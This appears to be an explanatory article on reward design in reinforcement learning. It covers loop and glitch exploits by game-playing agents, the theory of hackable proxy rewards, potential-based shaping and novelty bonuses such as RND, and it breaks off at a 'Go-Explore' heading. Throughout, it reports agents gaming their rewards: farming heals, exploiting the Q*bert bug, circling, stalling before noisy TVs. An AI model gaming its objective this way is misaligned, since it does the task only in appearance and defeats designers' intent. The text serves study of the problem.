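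Other agents got stuck in a loop of fighting wild Pokémon near their home town and returning to the player's mother, who heals the player's Pokémon for free. At least one training run in five ended this way among agents that started with the Pokémon Charmander, agents with a memory, and agents that chose their own starting Pokémon.

Removing the healing reward stopped these loops, but the agents then almost never went to a Pokémon Center. A player whose Pokémon all faint restarts from the last Center visited, or from home if there is none, so these agents had to walk back from the beginning of the game after each of their eight to ten defeats per episode. With Squirtle, slightly more of them reached Cerulean City than agents with the reward, but they took about 3,500 steps longer on average and far fewer beat Misty.

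The agents that chose their own starter consistently picked Charmander, even though Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press, and the choice itself earns an event reward. With γ = 0.997, a one-step delay reduces that reward of 2 by 0.006. The reward for beating Brock, more than 3,000 steps later, is worth about 0.0002 at the time of the choice. Taking the nearest Pokémon was therefore reasonable for an agent with this discount factor, unless the choice also affected rewards before Brock.

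None of the agents reached the third gym. A tree blocks the way, and to remove it the player must find an item, teach the move Cut to a suitable Pokémon and use it in front of the tree. Pleines and colleagues think this would require a further reward, and warn that each refinement risks creating something new to exploit.

### A million points from blinking platforms

Another Q\*bert agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues found what they call an in-game bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the agent rapidly gained almost a million points before the time limit. The researchers did not know why.

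The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. In 30 test games with slightly different starts, the same network scored low 22 times. The best of the three Q\*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points, which is about what eight games near a million and 22 low ones would give, but no single game scored close to that average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so the differences between the three averages mostly reflect whether an agent had found the bug rather than how well it played.

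Simulators built for research have errors too. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They think the real problem in such cases is a false assumption by the designer, here that the simulator's physics would rule out sliding. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an agent for Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner, that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

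### Bug or clever play?

Krakovna and colleagues compare two surprising solutions. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. In another experiment, a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish between them. The first is admired and the second is considered a failure because only the first achieved what the designers wanted.

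Speedrunning, in which players try to finish a game as fast as possible, is a harder case. Many speedrunners use programming errors to walk through walls or skip whole levels. Communities often keep separate rankings for runs with and without such glitches. The same jump through a wall can count as skill in one ranking and disqualify the run in the other, even though the game's code and the player's button presses are identical.

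An agent could exploit a glitch of this sort in Pokémon Red. Wild encounters and critical hits look random, but the Game Boy's random numbers depend on the player's input, so the same presses with the same timing produce the same events. Pleines and colleagues note that speedrunners commonly exploit this, and that an agent might learn a sequence of presses that brings up a strong Pokémon and catches it on the first attempt. This is excellent play if the goal is to finish the game quickly, but it defeats the purpose of training an agent to cope with chance. To prevent it, Pleines and colleagues suggest random button presses at the start of each episode.

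Whether an experimenter should mind an exploit depends on the purpose of the experiment, not on what the game's programmers intended. The programmers of Q\*bert in the early 1980s probably did not intend the platforms to blink for a million points. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who uses Atari games to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given objective has no reason to care if it uses a loophole. Someone who wants an agent that plays Q\*bert as people do has to rule out the blinking platforms and also the suicidal jumps, even though the jumps break no rule of the game.

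### Can a reward be safe to maximise?

Since loops and loopholes are so easy to overlook, it would help to know which rewards an agent cannot exploit. Skalse and colleagues studied this mathematically. They compare a true reward, which captures the intended goal exactly, with a proxy, the reward on which the agent trains. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

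where J is the average return of a policy. In other words, an agent could switch from one policy to the other, raise its training reward and do worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It gives the same reward to some plans whose true values differ, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

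This safety disappears if the robot is allowed to act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though its true reward is higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the reward depends only on what happens at the current step.

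The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can choose randomly between policies at the start of an episode. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never reverse each other's rankings and neither is constant. They then share a best policy and a worst one. Under the true reward, a policy in between might be worth as much as playing the best policy 30% of the time and the worst one otherwise, while under the proxy the equivalent figure might be 60%. Playing the best policy 45% of the time is then better than this policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies identically. A separate proof covers agents that must sample each action separately.

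The theorem applies even when the policies are limited to those that come close to the highest proxy reward, or to those that are almost free of randomness. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, like the robot with fixed plans, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant.

The theorem does not show that an agent will exploit the reward of any particular game. Points in Pong are a hackable proxy for winning, because one lopsided win can outweigh a narrow loss, but an agent that learns to score 21–0 every time also wins every game. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the two policies being compared differ by a trivial amount, or if training would never reach them. It also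 counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely.

Researchers have tested how often training on a proxy does harm. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and gave each a random true reward. They made proxies by blending the true reward with a second random one in different proportions, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended lower than it had been at an earlier stage. Such drops were less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward, and less severe when the agent discounted the future heavily. Skalse and colleagues cite another study, with handmade proxies, in which optimisation led to reward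 hacking in five of nine settings. Neither figure applies directly to commercial games, whose scores were designed to entertain people.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, which is closer to what a game designer needs to know. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human play, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Points in Pong are not hackable by this definition. If human players who race better in CoastRunners also tend to score higher, then the score in that game is hackable, because the boat that circles in the lagoon outscores them but never finishes the race.

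## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for intermediate steps can speed up learning, but they also led the bicycle agent to ride in circles and the Pokémon agent to farm health from Zubats. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best.

The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), its potential, usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the game's own reward,

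$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent earns roughly the increase in potential when it moves to a more promising state, and loses it when it moves back. According to the theorem, a policy is best with these extra rewards exactly when it is best without them, whatever potentials the designer picks.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Take an episode of three steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

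$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)$$

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so it cancels. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way. Only the two ends remain, and for an episode of N steps the sum is

$$\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts. The other term shrinks to zero if the game never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the game does end, the designer can remove the term by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the difference in return between any two policies stays the same.

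If the starting state varies, potential-based shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every policy's expected return, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves. Because the change is the same for every policy, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and meets Skalse and colleagues' strict standard for a reward that an agent cannot hack.

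The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping reward does not have this form, there is some game and original reward for which no policy that is best with the shaping is best without it. Suppose that a bonus pays 3 points more in total for one route to the end of the game than for another from the same state. If the game's own reward favours the other route by 1 point, the bonus reverses the choice. If all routes from any given state to the end earn the same total bonus, that total defines the state's potential, so the bonus is a potential difference.

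Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular game. For example, if a car can neither turn round nor start another lap, the agent cannot collect the same checkpoint bonuses repeatedly by driving in a loop. But the designer has to know the game well enough to be sure of this, and the designers of the rewards in the previous section did not know their games that well.

### A race track with four squares

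A car starts on square A of a ring of four squares, A, B, C and D. At each step it can stand still or drive to the next square. From D it can also cross the finish line, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, instead of driving on to A for another lap. With γ = 0.9, finishing by the shortest route takes four moves and is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29.

Suppose the designer adds a fixed bonus of 3 whenever the car enters B, C or D. A lap then earns 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, and the car can drive any number of laps.

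Now suppose the designer uses progress as a potential instead, with Φ = 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the four squares and 0 beyond the finish line. The move to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, the move to C earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, and the move to D earns 2.1. Leaving D costs 9, whether the car finishes or starts another lap. A full lap earns

$$2.7+0.9\times2.4+0.81\times2.1-0.729\times9=0$$

The table gives the discounted return of three ways to drive.

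| Policy | No shaping | Fixed bonus | Potential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finish at once | 7.29 | 15.42 | 7.29 |
| Drive one extra lap, then finish | 4.78 | 18.25 | 4.78 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 23.64 | 0 |

The fixed bonus makes circling the best policy. Shaping with the potential leaves the returns unchanged because the car starts on a square with a potential of 0. If A had a potential of 5 and the other potentials stayed the same, every number in the last column would be 5 lower.

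The potential still helps the agent learn, because the agent earns a positive reward on its first three moves instead of having to reach the finish line by luck. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misstatement by explaining that single steps of a loop can earn shaping rewards, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

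### Faults that shaping leaves in place

Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies the same, so it also preserves any fault in the original reward. In CoastRunners, where circling scored more than finishing, circling would still have scored more if a potential for progress had been added. If a chess agent earns as much by shuffling its pieces as by giving checkmate, shaping leaves the two returns equal, although it may affect which habit the agent learns first.

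The theorem also depends on how the software handles the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent is one step from both, in a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

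An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last move, but Grześ shows that this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Ignoring this rule can cause stalling. Suppose finishing the small race earned a reward of only 5, and the software cut episodes off after six moves but left the last square's potential as it was. Finishing would be worth 3.65. A car that drove to D and stayed there until the cut-off would keep 0.9⁶ × 9 = 4.78 points of shaping reward without finishing.

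Setting the last square's potential to zero is meant for cut-offs that the learning method treats as real endings. After a truncation, the method should instead add an estimate of what the agent would still have earned. That estimate already includes the later loss of the potential, so the last square should keep its potential, because setting it to zero would subtract the potential twice.

### Small rewards for standing still

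Designers often use the distance to the goal, with a minus sign, as the potential. In a grid world that Ng, Harada and Russell tested, moves succeeded 80% of the time, and their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, as Klassen reports. Eight squares from the goal, it was −10. They did not discount, so an agent that stayed put received no shaping reward. With γ = 0.99, it would have received

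$$0.99\times(-10)-(-10)=0.1$$

on every step. This looks like a survival bonus, and an agent that stands still forever collects 10 points in total.

Unlike a survival bonus, shaping gives the same 10 points to an agent that leaves and goes straight to the goal, where the potential is 0. If the agent first waits k steps, it receives 10(1 − γᵏ) while waiting and 10γᵏ afterwards, which also totals 10. Waiting therefore adds no shaping reward, and it delays the game's own reward for reaching the goal.

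This balance holds only over the whole episode, which an agent in training may not yet account for. After 20 steps of standing still, it has collected 1.8 points. If all its value estimates started at 0, it now rates standing still above any action it hasn't tried, so it keeps standing still. Random exploration can correct this, but it may take a long time.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for avoiding the problem. If r is the game's reward on an ordinary step and Q₀ is the starting estimate, staying in a state should satisfy

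$$r+\gamma\,\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)\le(1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

With Q₀ = 0 and a potential of −10, the game must impose a penalty of at least 0.1 per step. They also show that negative potentials reward small steps in the wrong direction. For example, a move from −10 to −10.05 earns about 0.05. With positive potentials, small steps toward the goal are penalized, so a move from 10 to 10.05 loses about 0.05.

Time limits also upset the balance. An agent that stands still for 100 steps at a potential of −10 has collected 6.3 of its 10 points when the episode stops. If the software then counts the final potential as zero, the agent receives 10 points on the last step only because time ran out. An agent that cannot see the clock will attribute those points to the place where it was.

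Something like this happened in one of Müller and Kudenko's experiments. An agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, lost 1 point per step and had 250 steps per episode. Müller and Kudenko had lowered all the potentials by a constant so that the shaping would offset the step penalty. In some training runs, the agent quickly learned the way to the goal. In others, it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had been cut off, and did not learn the task within the training budget.

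### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a value-based agent learns the same way whether it receives potential-based shaping rewards or instead starts with its estimate for every action in state s raised by the potential Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two agents change their estimates by the same amounts and choose actions with the same probabilities.

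The race track shows why. Suppose the shaped agent starts with estimates of 0 and drives from B to C. It receives a shaping reward of 2.4, so its estimate for that move is 2.4 too low. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of 3 on B and 6 on C and receives no reward for the move. The move looks worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 3, so this agent's estimate is also 2.4 too low. The two agents' errors match on every later step too, because the shaping reward exactly makes up for the difference between their starting estimates.

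Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the difference does not affect which action looks best. If the potential also depends on the action, the difference can vary between actions, and the agent has to add the potential back to its estimates before choosing, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

Wiewiora's proof covers agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. In a neural network, changing one estimate also changes others, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence still holds. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

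Because of this equivalence, a bad potential amounts to a set of wrong guesses that the agent has to correct through experience. This slows learning even though the best policy stays the same. If the guesses are too low, Wiewiora notes, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, whatever the agent tries turns out worse than it guessed, so it moves on to something else. In games without randomness, the time then grows only polynomially.

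The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of 0 and all others have negative values, so the agent only has to find the action with a value of 0. However, a designer who already knew the state values would have little need to train an agent.

Even this potential can fail if it does not match the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested it on their grid with a reward only at the goal. The agent learned quickly with starting estimates of 0, but with estimates of 1 or −1 it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When the estimates started at 1, the agent had to try every action repeatedly before it could tell which was best. At −1, the estimate for the first action it tried often rose above the others, so the agent kept repeating that action even if it was bad.

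### Choosing and scaling the potential

Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to all potentials except those at the end of an episode. This shifts the reward by a fixed amount on every step before the last, which can cancel a mismatch with the agent's starting estimates. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step has a penalty of 1 point, and they used the car's speed as the potential. The agent learned best when the shift was +1 per step, which cancelled the penalty. With γ = 0.99, this shift requires a constant of −100.

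The potentials also have to be small enough. If D on the race track had a potential of 12, crossing the finish line would earn 10 − 12 = −2. Finishing would still be the best policy, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 would at first learn to avoid the line. For such an agent, Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping every potential below the reward for reaching the goal.

Another approach is to have the agent learn the potential from its experience, as in *APF+* (2025) and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025). *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant. Adamczyk and colleagues tested constants from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps. The median score relative to human play was highest with a constant of about 2. Their proof that learning converges covers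 positive constants only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99, so it does not explain this result.

The comparison for individual games makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it uses whichever of the six constants worked best in each game. Until the agent has found a reward, its estimates contain no information about where the reward is, so this potential cannot lead it to the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

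A potential can also come from a model trained on much more than the game. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door. They gave pairs of pictures to a small vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and had it choose the picture closer to the goal. A network trained on these choices supplied the potential, which they capped at 0.9 because reaching the goal gave a reward of 1.

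The model's answers on the button task were right only 59% of the time, yet the agent learned faster than with a hand-designed reward. On two tasks where the answers were no better than chance, the shaping helped only slightly. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the network's output directly to the reward, agents on these two tasks did worse than with the sparse reward alone.

They also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents learned clearly faster once 60% of the answers were right. When most answers were wrong, they learned more slowly at first than without shaping. But even when every answer was wrong, the agents eventually learned to open the door, which is consistent with the theorem.

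In this method, as in Adamczyk and colleagues', the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the theorem still holds if the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is the same as the one subtracted when it leaves. Software that stores old moves and trains on them again can easily break this rule by combining an old potential for the departure with a new one for the arrival, so that the amounts added and subtracted for a state no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko recalculate both with the newest potential. The agent then faces a series of slightly different problems, each with the same best policies, but there is no general proof that a neural network will learn well from such a series.

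### Learning from shaped rewards, playing for the sparse one

Many useful bonuses, including most novelty bonuses, are not potential differences. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to convert any bonus into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. Later work showed that this conversion could change the best policy, and proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training instead. The agent then finishes with the right objective, but removing the bonus may not get it out of a local optimum it has already settled into.

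A different solution, called *action guidance*, is to train two agents. An auxiliary agent learns from shaped rewards, and a main agent learns only from the sparse reward. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested this on a small war game called µRTS. At first the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the moves, so the main agent sees rewards that it would rarely reach by itself. The auxiliary agent's share then falls, usually to zero. Both agents learn from the same games, with a correction for how likely each would have been to make the moves played.

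Huang and Ontañón compared this with ordinary training on either the sparse or the shaped reward. In one task, the sparse reward was 1 for each combat unit produced. In another, it was 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss against an opponent that moved mostly at random. The shaped rewards included points for harvesting resources, constructing buildings and attacking. In some versions, the main agent also skipped any batch of play in which it had received no reward. The table gives the average sparse reward per game over ten training runs.

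| Training method | Combat units | Random opponent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse reward only | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, quick handover | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, quick handover, skipping | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Guidance, slow handover | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, slow handover, skipping | 6.96 | 0.52 |

Agents trained on the shaped reward rarely won, because they could collect points without winning. In one recorded game, such an agent had built workers, soldiers and barracks but had not won after 6,000 time steps. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440. In the production task, agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource before they built any soldiers, while the main agent trained with a quick handover and skipping learned to do both at once.

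The results depend heavily on the speed of the handover. The main agent never learned to beat the random opponent when the handover was quick, and it copied the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting everything first when the handover was slow. Even the best average, 0.52, came with a spread of 0.35 between runs. The main agent also needs the auxiliary agent to reach the sparse reward occasionally. If the shaped reward leads the auxiliary agent into a loop before it has ever won a game, the main agent has no wins to learn from.

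## Rewards for novelty and the distractions they create

Shaping with a potential requires at least a rough idea of which states are promising. An exploration bonus does not. The agent earns it for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, so it has something to learn from even in a game where it has never scored. On each step it receives

$$r_t=e_t+i_t$$

where e is the game's own reward and i is the bonus.

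Novelty helps only if new states bring the agent closer to a reward. In the ten-choice lock, every wrong combination is new the first time the agent tries it, but it doesn't help the agent find the right one. An agent that never repeated a combination would still need 4.9 million tries on average, half as many as random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agent can reach the next ledge from one it has just reached for the first time.

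### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two versions from earlier work:

$$i=\frac{1}{n(s)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first visit to a state earns 1 point with both formulas, and the hundredth earns 0.01 with the first formula and 0.1 with the second. An agent that visited one state 10,000 times would collect about 10 points with the first formula and 199 with the second. Visiting 10,000 different states would earn it 10,000 points with either.

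In most Atari games, nearly every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so nearly every count would be 1. One solution is to count something coarser, such as positions on the map, as the navigation reward in Pokémon Red does. Another is the pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of a picture from the pictures seen so far, then trains on the new picture once and gives a higher estimate ρ′. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be n/N and ρ′ would be (n + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of pictures so far. Solving for n gives

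$$n=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.18, the agent has seen a similar picture about once before, and if it rises only to 0.101, about 90 times. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, in 2016 a DQN agent with a count-based bonus explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, with an average score of about 3,700.

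### Rewarding prediction errors

A bonus can also come from a network that predicts what the agent will see next. The worse the prediction, the larger the bonus:

$$i_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here x is the picture, a is the action, f is the prediction, and φ condenses a picture into a shorter list of numbers called features. The network trains on the agent's experience, so its errors shrink in familiar places.

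Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a network with fixed random parameters worked well, and agents using them collected more game reward than random play in 70% of the Atari games. Features learned by guessing which action the agent had taken between two frames also worked well, and agents using them beat random play in 75% of the games. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels.

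Seeking novelty probably leads to high scores because game designers show players new things as they advance. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates unfamiliar patterns, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the network already predicts well. Burda and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from the agents. An agent can learn to score highly in Breakout from a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, so one that could tell when it had died might have done well merely by surviving.

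Sometimes the bonus happened to match the game's goal. OpenAI reports that in Bowling, agents rewarded for prediction errors played better than agents trained on the clipped score, which teaches agents to avoid strikes. The researchers think the agents rewarded for errors were attracted to the scoreboard's hard-to-predict flashing after a strike.

In Pong, the bonus led the agent to stall against the built-in opponent, trying to prolong the game rather than win it. When agents rewarded for prediction errors controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator started cycling through background colours and stopped responding. More training would not have taught these agents to win, because their reward did not depend on winning.

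### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received the bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

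The network can never learn to predict a random channel. Suppose the television has 30 equally likely channels and the bonus is the surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what happened. Even a perfect network gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so every switch earns about 3.4, however often the agent has switched before. With γ = 0.99, switching forever is worth 340. Even if the experimenter multiplies the bonus by 0.01, switching forever is worth 3.4, which is still more than the goal. As with the survival bonus, if reaching the goal ends the episode and the bonuses with it, an agent that perfectly maximised its reward would stay in front of the television.

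According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991 and described the method's weakness the same year: random noise keeps earning the agent reward. His remedy was to reward decreases in the error instead, since predictions of pure noise never improve. Features learned by predicting which action the agent took offer partial protection, because they tend to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect. They fail when the agent can trigger the noise itself, for example by changing the channel on a TV.

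Experimenters can create a noisy TV by accident. One source is "sticky actions", random repeats of the previous action that keep agents from memorising Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, whether one more step would take it into the next room depended on whether the software repeated an action, so the network could never predict the next picture. The agent's final average score was 400, the combined value of the key and the first door.

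### Matching a random network

Random network distillation (RND) avoids predicting the future. It uses two networks that both turn a picture into a list of numbers. The target network has random parameters that never change. The predictor trains on the pictures the agent has seen and tries to produce the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$i_t=\lVert \hat f(x_{t+1})-f(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

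The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same picture. The predictor can in principle match them, because the target is a kind of network it can represent. A large error therefore mostly indicates that the agent has seen few similar pictures.

To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with some examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when the training set contained more examples of it. The experiment suggests that ordinary training does not generalise well enough for the predictor to match the target on every possible picture. If it did, there would be no bonus for new places.

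OpenAI calls RND immune to the noisy-TV problem. The claim seems right for a television with a limited number of channels, since each becomes familiar. It is less clear for a screen of static, where every picture is new and the bonus depends on how well the predictor generalises from one pattern of noise to another.

The agent kept separate value estimates for the game's reward and the novelty bonus. The bonus estimate included bonuses from later episodes, while the reward estimate stopped at the end of the current one. A player who dies attempting a risky jump towards a secret room loses little except the time needed to get back, but an agent whose bonuses ended with the game would be too cautious to try. If the game's rewards also continued past death, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

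The table gives average final scores after about two billion frames per game, with sticky actions.

| Game | PPO | PPO with prediction error | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
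| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Plain PPO scored 2,497 in Montezuma's Revenge, while the PPO agent in the RUDDER experiments scored 0 with a tenth as many frames. Random play finds the key once in a few hundred thousand steps, so very long training lets an agent make some progress without a novelty bonus. RND still made a large difference in three of the six games, but it achieved nothing in Pitfall.

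RND agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but seldom finished it. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent therefore has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening nearer doors. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps with short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans this long.

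### Dancing with skulls

Once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often stayed near dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge they jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall. They suggest that such moments are hard to reach without dying, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and the predictor's error on them stays high.

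This is stalling, even though the agent is busy and takes risks. It was probably a local optimum, because finishing the level would have brought both points and new rooms. Treating the bonus separately may have encouraged this behavior, since the agent's expected bonuses did not end when it died.

### Novelty measured in steps

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an observation should count as new only if it takes some effort to reach. An agent can reach a new television picture in one step by changing the channel, so the picture earns no reward, however surprising it is.

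Their agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations from the current episode. A network, trained on pairs of observations from earlier play, estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within about five steps. If C is close to 1 when the current observation is within easy reach of something in memory, and close to 0 when it is not, the bonus is

$$b=\alpha(\beta-C)$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. Observations with a high enough bonus go into the memory, which the software empties after each episode. The constant β affects how long the agent wants an episode to last. With β = 0.5, familiar places carry a penalty, which works well when all episodes have the same length. For episodes of varying length, Savinov and colleagues prefer β = 1, so that the agent never gains by ending an episode to escape penalties.

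The experiments used randomly generated 3D mazes, where each visit to the goal earned 10 points and an episode lasted two minutes. For reference, one agent received a bonus for each new square of the maze it visited, based on coordinates the other agents could not see. The second-to-last column shows results for the version whose reachability network kept training along with the agent.

| Test | PPO | Prediction error | Reachability | Reachability, retrained | True coordinates |
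|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distant goal | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| Goal behind doors | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Squares covered, no goal | 191 | 72 | 475 | 472 | 796 |
| Easier goal | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Easier goal, static on screen | 11.6 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 28.2 | 38.8 |

In a maze with no goal, the agent rewarded for prediction errors covered less ground than the agent with no reward. It had learned to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition, because firing changed the picture in ways that were hard to predict. This distraction was unplanned, since firing was one of the standard actions. When the experimenters removed the firing action, the agent tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view.

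The test with static, in which random noise filled a quarter of the screen, is harder to interpret. The reachability agents still did best among those without access to coordinates, but plain PPO, which has no bonus to distract it, also lost more than half its score. Much of the drop in scores therefore came from the noise making the screen harder to read, not from agents being attracted to it.

### Go-Explore

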